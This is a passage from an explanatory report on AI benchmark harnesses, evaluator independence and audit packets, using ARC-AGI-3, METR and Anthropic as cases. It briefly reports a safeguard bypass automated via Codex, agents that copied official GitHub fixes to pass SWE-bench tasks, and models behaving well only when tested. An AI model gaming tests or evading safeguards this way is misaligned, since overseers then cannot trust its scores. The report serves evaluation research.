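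Astra's Standard score was also twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize does not explain this odd result. At "none", the model may reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at "low" it may reason in private and then lose that reasoning. That would fit what ARC Prize saw in June, but each setting was run only once, so the difference could also be chance.

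The "none" row also casts some doubt on the usual explanation of the adapter's success. If that setting switches off private reasoning, the adapter has nothing to retain, yet the score rises by 61.5 points. Compaction, or some other difference between the harnesses, would have to account for most of that gain. Running Astra with one setting changed at a time would show how much each contributes.

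All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 per run that ARC Prize's testing policy allows, and the most expensive cost nearly five times that amount. In June, ARC Prize had promised a hard limit on spending per game after Opus 4.8 went over budget. If earlier models ran under such a limit and Astra did not, some of Astra's lead may come from the extra spending.

### Who built and ran the adapter

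Press accounts tend to credit the adapter to OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasts ARC Prize's "own harness" with OpenAI's. Buntz (2026) calls the adapter "OpenAI-specific" in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. OpenAI encouraged this reading by referring to "our responses API harness" in a footnote to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

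ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it runs ARC-AGI-3 evaluations itself, from its own public code repository, and that the adapter uses "provider-designed context-management features". So OpenAI designed the memory features, and ARC Prize ran the test and published both sets of scores. The policy does not identify who wrote the code that connects the features to the games.

For its July result, OpenAI tested its own model, Sol, on public games. The September result came from the benchmark's owner, which used unpublished games and a different model. The September result supports OpenAI's general point that memory settings matter, but it doesn't confirm the figures for Sol.

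### Which humans Astra matched

By April, well before it tested Astra, ARC Prize had changed the human baseline it used at launch. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that each level's baseline had been the second-best tester's result, and one lucky run could set a standard that was hard to match. ARC Prize replaced it with the median tester's result. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that a strong result on one level could make up for a weak one elsewhere.

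ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together raised scores by about half a point. They could matter more to a high-scoring system. Suppose the second-best tester took 16 actions on a level and the median tester took 20. An AI that took 20 would have scored 64% under the old baseline and would score 100% under the new one.

The median also covers only the testers who completed the level. In one public game, sp80, just 2 of 12 players finished every level. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two testers solved each one. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra in the adapter at full effort used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. In the launch post, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called this effectively "human parity" without naming the harness, but the comparison is only with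 people who succeeded.

### The comparison that mixed harnesses

OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%. Astra's score comes from the adapter, while the other two come from the standard harness. In the footnote, OpenAI states that Astra's run had two settings changed, but does not state that the other two runs lacked those changes.

In that row, Astra leads Sol by 92.1 points. With both models in the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%, a lead of 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points are the difference between Astra's scores in the two harnesses. The same mistake more than doubles Astra's lead over Opus 5, from 32.5 points to 69.7.

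The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had made the comparison without mentioning the harness. It also reported that OpenAI changed several other figures after publication.

Running both models in the adapter would also be fair. The nearest available figure for Sol is the 38.3% that OpenAI measured on the public games. If Sol scored about the same on the Semi-Private games, Astra would still lead by around 60 points. The improvement is real and large, though the faulty comparison exaggerates it.

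### A near-perfect score for Claude Opus 5

Other companies soon showed that a harness could help models besides Astra. Strands Agents is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Its developers report in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% when running in the toolkit. They compare this with the model's official score of 30.16% and conclude that much of a model's intelligence goes unused without a harness.

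They don't name the task set, but they say the agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games". ARC-AGI-3 has exactly 25 public games, so the score almost certainly comes from those. The 30.16% comes from the 55 Semi-Private games. ARC Prize never puts public scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

The agent also had tools that the official test does not provide. It could search a log of the whole game, and write and run Python programs before choosing a move. The developers describe their harness as the one their users ship to production, but their published code contains instructions for formatting ARC-AGI-3 moves and tools taken from PRO-LONG, a harness ARC Prize had used in early tests of the benchmark. This would probably disqualify the harness under Chollet's rule.

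Still, Opus 5 solved the games with these tools, and the developers released the code, so others can check the claim. Strands Agents also reports that Nvidia's harness reached 100% with the same model. These results are good evidence that Opus 5 can solve such puzzles with the right harness. They don't show that it equals Astra, or that it would do as well on games the harness builders had never seen.

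### Scoring a model or a system

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it wants to compare models that nobody has specially helped. If every company used its own harness, the top score might go to the company with the best harness engineers. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general intelligence should need only its own visible notes.

The same harness can handicap one model more than another. When a harness discards private reasoning, a model that reasons in its replies loses little, while a model trained to reason in private can lose nearly everything. The human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. Taking that memory away from a model makes the comparison with people less equal.

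A tailored harness avoids this problem, but its score measures the model and harness together. Someone who runs Astra in other software without OpenAI's memory features may get results closer to the Standard score. The adapter's result is also harder to inspect, because ARC Prize publishes replays of the games but can't see the private reasoning that OpenAI's system carries from one move to the next.

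The boundary between a model and its harness isn't always clear. *ARC-AGI-3* cites chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks a model to reason step by step. Researchers first used this technique with existing models, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. ARC Prize expects other good harness ideas to be built into models too. A company may also run tools behind its interface where no tester can see them, so even a "model score" measures whatever the company runs behind that interface.

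The adapter score is the better guide to what Astra can do with OpenAI's recommended settings, but only the Standard score can fairly be used to rank it against the other models in OpenAI's table. ARC Prize now plans to report both, with labels.

### Smaller gaps on other benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case because a player has to remember what happened over hundreds of moves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified. Changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Ten reruns of one unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points, so chance alone would not usually produce changes that large. Liu and Han found smaller effects on the same benchmark, but they used other models and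 harnesses.

Configuration can change a model's score even on a quiz. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the same model scored between 74% and 80% under different configurations. Popular testing libraries word the questions differently and use different values for temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is.

The largest differences came from the company hosting the model. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on GLM-4.6, a model with openly available weights, through 15 hosting services and got scores from around 80% to below 40%. It traced such differences to faults like empty or truncated answers, settings that never reached the model, and token limits lower than the provider had advertised. When an outsider gets a much lower score than the developer, the cause may therefore be a faulty hosting service rather than an exaggerated claim. The problem is worst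 just after a model is released, when the most people are looking at its scores.

### OpenAI's advice to evaluators

In late May 2026, about three months before it launched Astra, OpenAI published its playbook for outside evaluators. The playbook's main recommendation is that evaluators decide what claim a test should support before they choose a harness.

| Claim | Suitable harness | What to report |
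|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task (strong elicitation) | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | The setup, the effort and cost, and why the setup is a reasonable stand-in for real use |
| One system outperforms another (controlled comparison) | A shared harness, or a fixed group of harnesses chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared conditions and their known limitations |
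| A system's safeguards withstand attack (safeguard test) | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | The safeguards, the method of attack, the harness and the attacker's budget |

This is good advice. By its terms, Astra's 62.7% belongs to a controlled comparison and its 99.9% to strong elicitation. OpenAI also tells evaluators to label any comparison between systems that ran in different optimised setups. But it went against the spirit of that rule in its own launch table, which put a score from the adapter beside scores from the standard harness.

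The playbook praises METR for announcing its move to a new test harness and re-evaluating models under it. ARC Prize also announced its new prompt in June, but it left the six older scores as they were.

OpenAI describes a test of GPT-5.5's safeguards by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's experts found a way past the safeguards and used Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, to build software that applied it on every turn. This method worked on all the malicious hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied. Testers who only typed requests by hand might have judged the safeguards to be much stronger.

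OpenAI has an interest in how people take this advice, because better elicitation raises the scores that help sell its models, and Codex is one of its products. It is reasonable to ask evaluators to run a baseline in Codex for OpenAI's own models, since many customers use them that way. But OpenAI also suggests the open-source Codex CLI as a common harness for comparing different companies' systems. OpenAI develops Codex alongside its own models, so a rival's model could be at a disadvantage in it, just as OpenAI says Sol was in ARC Prize's harness. An evaluator could check for this by also running each model in its own developer's harness.

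In the July post, OpenAI recommended that people comparing models rely on tests that use its preferred settings. These settings are sensible defaults for OpenAI's models, but OpenAI gave no evidence that they suit other developers' models.

Some of the advice goes against OpenAI's interests, because stronger elicitation also raises scores on tests for dangerous abilities, where a developer may prefer low ones. OpenAI tells evaluators to call a result a lower bound if performance is still improving when the budget runs out. It also warns that giving an attacker too large a budget can make a danger look worse than it is. That is true, but someone other than the developer should decide what budget is realistic for an attacker.

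Outsiders can test much of this advice, as ARC Prize did when it ran Astra both ways. OpenAI's guidance to evaluators on getting the strongest performance from its models is harder to check. An evaluator can confirm that a suggested method raises the score, but only OpenAI knows whether it has a better one that it didn't share.

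## What makes an evaluator independent

If only the developer knows whether it has shared its best methods, one remedy is to send in an outsider to check. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let evaluators do that. How much weight an outsider's report deserves depends partly on the outsider's independence, but the word has several meanings, and an evaluator can be independent in one sense and not in another.

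### Six parts of independence

A company can influence an evaluator through any of the following, and it may control some of them and not others.

| Part | How a company could use it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Give repeat business to lenient evaluators | A pooled fund, or donations |
| Selection | Pick the evaluator most likely to approve | Assignment by lot or by a neutral body |
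| Access | Withdraw it after a bad report | A legal right to access |
| Method | Steer the tests towards questions with comfortable answers | The evaluator's own plan, recorded before testing |
| Publication | Block, delay or redact the findings | No veto, and public notice of redactions |
| Ties | Benefit from shareholdings, friendships and hopes of a job | Recusal and cooling-off periods |

An evaluator's independence suffers most when the developer both chooses and pays it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Banks would have had much less power over the grades if they had paid for ratings but couldn't choose the agency. Kalkar and colleagues fear that AI evaluation will have the same problem, because developers now choose and pay their own evaluators.

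*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* separates control over an evaluation's design from control over the computers, data, money and model access it runs on. Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in an international test of AI agents in 2025. Its researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran any of the models. In the twelve African evaluation projects the paper examines, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources were at most partly independent. The paper counts a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, but counts free credits from a provider as only partly the evaluator's, since the provider can take them back.

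An evaluator may also control only part of the method. For example, it may write every question but have no say in what counts as harm or how the scorer grades an answer.

Evaluators can have personal ties to a developer even when their funding creates no conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from assessing a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares. They would also stop evaluation firms from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, a practice US law has restricted for financial auditors since 2002. Friendships and shared beliefs are harder to regulate. There are few qualified evaluators, many know the developers' staff socially, and both groups tend to think about AI risk in similar ways.

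Independence is different from competence and access. A company's own safety team has both but is not independent, while a customer with an ordinary account may be completely independent but unable to learn much. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise as a separate requirement, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong, for example when a model behaves well only because it is being trained or tested. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company's other three requirements are financial and operational independence, enough access to see how models were trained and safeguarded, and freedom to publish.

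### An unpaid evaluator that can lose its access

METR takes no payment from AI companies. It runs on donations, although the companies it works with have given it access to their models and tokens to run them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. For years that access was voluntary. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the group said it had tried informal pre-release evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but had no formal commitments from them.

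An evaluator in this position has a reason to soften an unfavorable report. The scholar Meredith Whittaker has argued that researchers who depend on industry's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access, even if nobody censors them. METR has admitted that a similar concern, the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders, influenced how it and Redwood Research drafted and redacted the report on their inquiry into OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

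But METR has also published criticism that an evaluator afraid of losing access would have kept to itself. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that a survey on the use of Anthropic's models had too small a sample and questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. This is good evidence that revocable access doesn't always silence an evaluator, but it is only one case, and there is no way to count the criticisms that evaluators have withheld.

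METR's critics mostly object to its ties, a concern that refusing payment doesn't address. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who have questioned its independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on the effects of changing these arrangements comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, randomly assigning 233 of 473 plants to it and leaving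 the rest in the old one.

In the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. Auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants, a procedure called a *back-check*. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the back-checks indicated that 59% did. The auditors' readings tended to cluster just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

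This is stronger evidence than the medical studies of sponsorship can offer. The two groups of plants differed only by chance, so the new rules must have caused the change in reporting.

The researchers changed payment, selection and checking together, so the experiment does not show which of the new rules mattered most. A proposal for AI that copied the central fund but skipped the back-checks would go beyond the evidence.

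Back-checks would also be harder to do on AI. An engineer can return to the same chimney a few days later with the same kind of instrument and expect a similar reading. But two honest evaluators can get very different scores for the same model because they used different harnesses, as happened with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A second evaluator could catch false reporting by regrading a random sample of the saved outputs, but this would not show whether the first evaluator had tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability.

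The market for AI evaluation is also much smaller. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so an auditor who upset one of them could find work elsewhere. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and few evaluators are able to test them, so a lottery would keep selecting the same ones. Gujarat also had a regulator that could order a polluting plant to close. Without a regulator with comparable power, an AI company could refuse access to an evaluator it didn't want.

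The lesson still applies to AI evaluation. Auditors reported more truthfully when somebody checked their work and the company they audited no longer chose or paid them.

### A benchmark paid for by a company it tested

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, up from about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI then added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support, which few people noticed until January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned the problems and could see most of them and their solutions.

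Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose it earlier. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

No one has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. Accepting the money wasn't wrong either, since expert mathematicians are expensive and few other funders were offering to pay them. The problem was that OpenAI also had the questions and answers, and influenced when the public learned about the arrangement. OpenAI had also run the test itself, but in December many readers took the 25% for a result on an exam independent of OpenAI.

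Disclosure in November would have let readers take this into account. Problems that the funder has never seen are a better safeguard, because the benchmark's owner can use them to check the score. Epoch AI began preparing a set of such problems.

### Rivals as critics

A rival company has the skill to find a model's faults and no wish to hide them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models. They published the results that August, and OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind.

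Anthropic reported that, overall, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. It also saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models respected the priority of instructions well but were less good at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety training. Anthropic's praise for o3 deserves more weight than its criticism of GPT-4o, because Anthropic gains nothing from praising a competitor's model.

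Neither company had to hire an evaluator for this exercise, and each chose its own tests. But each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which may have encouraged both to be polite. A rival without such an arrangement can be blunter, as the Cohere researchers were about Chatbot Arena, but readers then have to allow for hostility. That is easier when the critic's evidence is public. Cohere may have stood to gain from the criticism, but anyone could look up the scores of the two identical models its researchers had entered.

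### Evaluators inside the companies

The consulting firm Accenture was Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

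Anthropic selects and pays Accenture, so the arrangement fails two of the six tests. Anthropic says that money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter with minimum terms. Under those terms, companies that build the most capable AI models should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Accenture earns money by helping organisations deploy AI, so whether it meets the second term depends on how much of that business involves Anthropic.

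Publication became the main dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". As late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a syndicated Reuters report. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

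Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. It kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said that it redacts confidential material but lets evaluators disclose any major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but they matter more in AI evaluation because the facts a company wants to keep secret may be the ones that show how risky a model is.

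On 15 October, Anthropic announced three levels of access. The table is based on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish | Who is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Middle | More information | Their findings, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public | Nobody named |
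| Highest | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Much the same as the middle level | METR |

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

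Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the present system look more independent than it is, because a bank examiner works for the state and the bank can't choose its examiner, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Anthropic's rules also give the least freedom to new evaluators, whose early reports readers have the most reason to doubt.

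METR's next report came on 5 November. Anthropic says the work behind it began earlier in the year and was separate from the embedded programme. Using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. It also concluded that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a lot at stake in how people judged its candour.

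Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions. He also wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said Anthropic redacted the details because they were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

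Both reasons may be sincere, and an outsider can't tell how much of the redaction each one explains. The episode also shows that an evaluator can be free to publish its conclusion without being free to publish all the evidence for it. METR could have published even an unwelcome conclusion, but readers have to trust METR in place of Anthropic because some of the evidence is withheld. That is an improvement, since METR has less to gain, but it doesn't let anyone else repeat the calculation.

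### What the new laws require

Two American states passed laws in 2026 that deal with different halves of the problem. California's SB 813 concerns the evaluators. It lets an organisation apply to a state agency for designation as an *independent verification organisation*, a body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Applicants must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. According to Kalkar and colleagues, organisations that want the status must obtain it by 2028, but the law doesn't require any developer to use a designated organisation. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

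Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit that covers their assessments of catastrophic risk. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. The law does not specify who decides which auditors qualify.

Both laws, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, leave the choice of auditor to the company, and neither sets up a common fund to pay for audits. Illinois requires financial independence, but an audit fee is itself a financial tie. Someone will have to decide which payments count, and that decision could make the requirement strict or weak.

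The FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would require assessments every six months by organisations that the Department of Commerce licenses. The accord that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September includes independent evaluation among its four measures, but it is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

### Access, money or consequences

Proposals for better evaluation differ over what current evaluations lack. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage, puts access first and calls for private auditors to examine whole companies, including their security, their internal use of AI and how they make safety decisions. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious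 deception. It recommends that the leading developers adopt the second level soon and describes the top two as not yet feasible.

They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships, use standard contracts that discourage shopping around, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They are less definite about payment, and recommend urgently exploring alternatives to fees from the audited company. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more work if developers took their advice.

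Kalkar and colleagues first propose a fund that companies must pay into in advance, with an administrator that selects, assigns and pays the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose a replacement. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work and never for a particular result, so evaluators would get no bonus for finding more faults. Part of the fund would be set aside for replication and retesting, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block that spending. This reserve is the part of the plan most like Gujarat's back-checks.

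US financial regulation offers a precedent by requiring public companies to pay fees that support the board overseeing their auditors. Voluntary funding is a weaker safeguard. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta for further money.

Kalkar and colleagues also criticise embedded evaluation for encouraging outsiders to ask the questions that interest developers, such as whether a model could cause a catastrophe. They would rather have many evaluations of systems in use, such as a tutoring program in a school. They too have an interest in the outcome, since one of the four, Rumman Chowdhury, runs Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could compete for such work. Many of the institutions in their plan do not exist yet, including the fund, its administrator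 and the bodies that would certify evaluators.

A third difficulty is that a company may ignore what an evaluator finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models, of which 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers could find no specific and proportionate public response by the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. They also looked for effects on policy and found some in 40 of 211 cases, only one of which involved binding action.

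The 86% probably overstates how often companies do nothing. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding, and a company may fix a fault quietly to avoid admitting it. But the public has little reason to trust a fix that nobody can see, and the next evaluator can't test it. The figures also combine many kinds of evaluator, so they don't show whether companies respond more often to the more independent ones.

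These proposals are more compatible than their differing emphases suggest. Stephen Casper, the first-named author of the Belfer Center's study, also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. The order of reform matters, because a pooled fund would do little while companies can turn away the evaluators it pays, and METR's case suggests that payment isn't the main obstacle. A legal right of access, with someone other than the company choosing the evaluator, would change more. The Belfer Center's results also support adding a duty to respond.

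### Whether independence costs access

One serious objection from developers is that they will show their most sensitive files only to people they trust, so an evaluator that insists on complete independence may see very little. METR could judge Anthropic's risk report only because it had internal data to check the report against. An evaluator without that data would have had to accept the report's claims unchecked.

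The objection has little force against independent payment, since METR takes no fee and has the deepest access that Anthropic offers. It has more force against free publication, because the company fears leaks. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version.

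Choosing evaluators independently conflicts with giving them access only while developers grant access voluntarily. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires researchers who seek data from online platforms to show that their requests are necessary and proportionate, and it lets the platform propose an alternative. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar process for AI, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. They would also let an evaluator issue a formal finding of insufficient evidence, so that a company could not pass by withholding information.

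Until laws of this kind exist, the developers are partly right, because an evaluator may have to accept imperfect terms or learn nothing. Accepting them is reasonable if the evaluator publishes the terms with its results. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and limitations of its work at Anthropic. A reader who knows that an evaluator could not see a model's architecture can at least avoid relying on the evaluator's claims about it.

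Evaluators can check many published claims without making a deal with the developer. Anyone with an account can test a released model on public tasks and publish the score without the company's permission. A lone researcher can share all of a homemade agent's code and logs without losing a trade secret, but the only person willing to test it may be a friend. The friend's report is still useful if the friend chooses the tasks, keeps the right to publish a bad result and discloses the friendship.

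## The audit packet and what it should contain

An *audit packet* is the bundle of files that an operator releases with a claim so that outsiders can check it. A lone researcher who can't find an independent tester can still release one. Audit packets have no agreed standard, and researchers keep inventing their own formats. In *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a machine-readable record, now at version 0.4. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, comes with a "claim ledger", a spreadsheet that links each sentence and table cell to a line in a saved file.

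Most published claims come with much less. In *From Claim to Check* (ICML 2026), Chaudhury tried to verify 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers, using only what the developers had released with them. On a six-field rubric, Chaudhury could directly verify about 13 of the claims (21%). The others failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the test was incompletely described, or outsiders had no access to something the evaluation depended on.

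That was a small proof of concept with a custom rubric, but a larger study also found problems with most claims. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, graded 412 claims from 68 model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish with their models) and 24 benchmark reports. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated. The two papers used different scales, so the gap between 21% and 38% means little. A claim that readers can't verify may also still be true.

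### Ten items and the doubts they settle

| Item | Doubt it settles |
|---|---|
| The exact claim | What result would have proved it wrong? |
| Model version and settings | Did the score come from the model that people can use? |
| Harness code | How much did the software around the model contribute? |
| Prompts | Did the instructions give away part of the answer? |
| Raw transcripts | Did the system solve the task or find a shortcut? |
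| Scorer and the grade for each task | Would someone else grade the same outputs the same way? |
| Log of all runs and exclusions | Was this the only run or the best of ten? |
| Costs | Did one system get a bigger budget than its rival? |
| Deviations from the plan | Did the author change the question after seeing the answer? |
| Statement of interests | Who stood to gain, and who could have stopped publication? |

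The packet should state the exact claim to be checked. This is easy to do, and the rest of the packet is useless without it. "Our agent solves 70% of SWE-bench Verified" is too vague to check. A checkable version might read: "Version 3 of the agent, running on the model released on 4 May, solved 350 of 500 tasks in one run, with one attempt per task, a limit of $2 per task and no network access. We excluded no tasks."

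A score can't reveal cheating, so the audit packet should include transcripts. The models that fetched official bug fixes from GitHub in Liu and Han's early runs would have looked excellent in a results table. Authors are tempted to leave transcripts out because they are long and dull. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends using AI tools to read them, because agents now work on tasks for so long that people struggle to review every transcript.

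An operator should save the settings while the test is running. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checked cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds of fault, 120 combinations of benchmark and fault in all. It sometimes found a fault but couldn't measure how much the fault had changed the scores, because nobody could reconstruct the original configuration.

The log of runs matters most to a reader who worries about selective reporting. It is also the hardest item to verify, because a run that the operator never logged leaves no visible gap. Readers can partly check the log by comparing its costs with the operator's invoices. If the log lists three runs at $400 each and the model provider's invoice for that month is $4,000, the operator should be able to explain the $2,800 difference. Debugging may account for it, in which case the explanation also tells the reader how much debugging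 there was.

### Two checklists for reports

Two published checklists cover parts of this list. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation. Its card has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them (headed "integrity"), and who reviewed the work. Under each heading, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

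Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimum and 2 for full information. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on integrity. Just three reports gave any information about integrity, and none gave it in full. The reports therefore gave the least information about the facts a reader needs to judge a conflict of interest.

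*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out a narrower and more detailed standard, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts, for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Developers should report the exact model version, which safeguards were active, how many runs they did, how uncertain the scores are and how closely human graders agreed. They should also report what result would have overturned the conclusion, and how long the evaluators had to interpret the results before the company released the model. The time for interpretation is worth reporting because companies often prepare these reports in a rush before a launch.

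STREAM's summary checklist has no line about who paid the evaluators, and the audit card leaves most technical detail to other guides, so an author could sensibly use both. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from before STREAM existed against the standard, which gives later researchers a baseline for judging whether STREAM changes anything.

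Both checklists reward openness rather than good testing. A report that admits it had no outside review, and justifies this, can get full marks on Staufer and colleagues' checklist. Both checklists also call for descriptions where a packet would supply the files. A reader of a report that fully meets STREAM's criteria might learn that two graders agreed on 90% of answers, but could not regrade any of them. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders replicate the results, because the model, harness or questions may be private.

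### How a hash seals a file

A packet is of little use if its author can quietly edit it after a critic raises a question. A *cryptographic hash function* guards against this by turning a file of any length into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one.

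Finding a second file that matches a given digest by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A dishonest author might instead prepare an honest log and a doctored one in advance, and adjust both until their digests matched. That would still take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

An operator can seal a whole packet as follows:

1. Compute the digest of every file and list the names and digests in a *manifest*.
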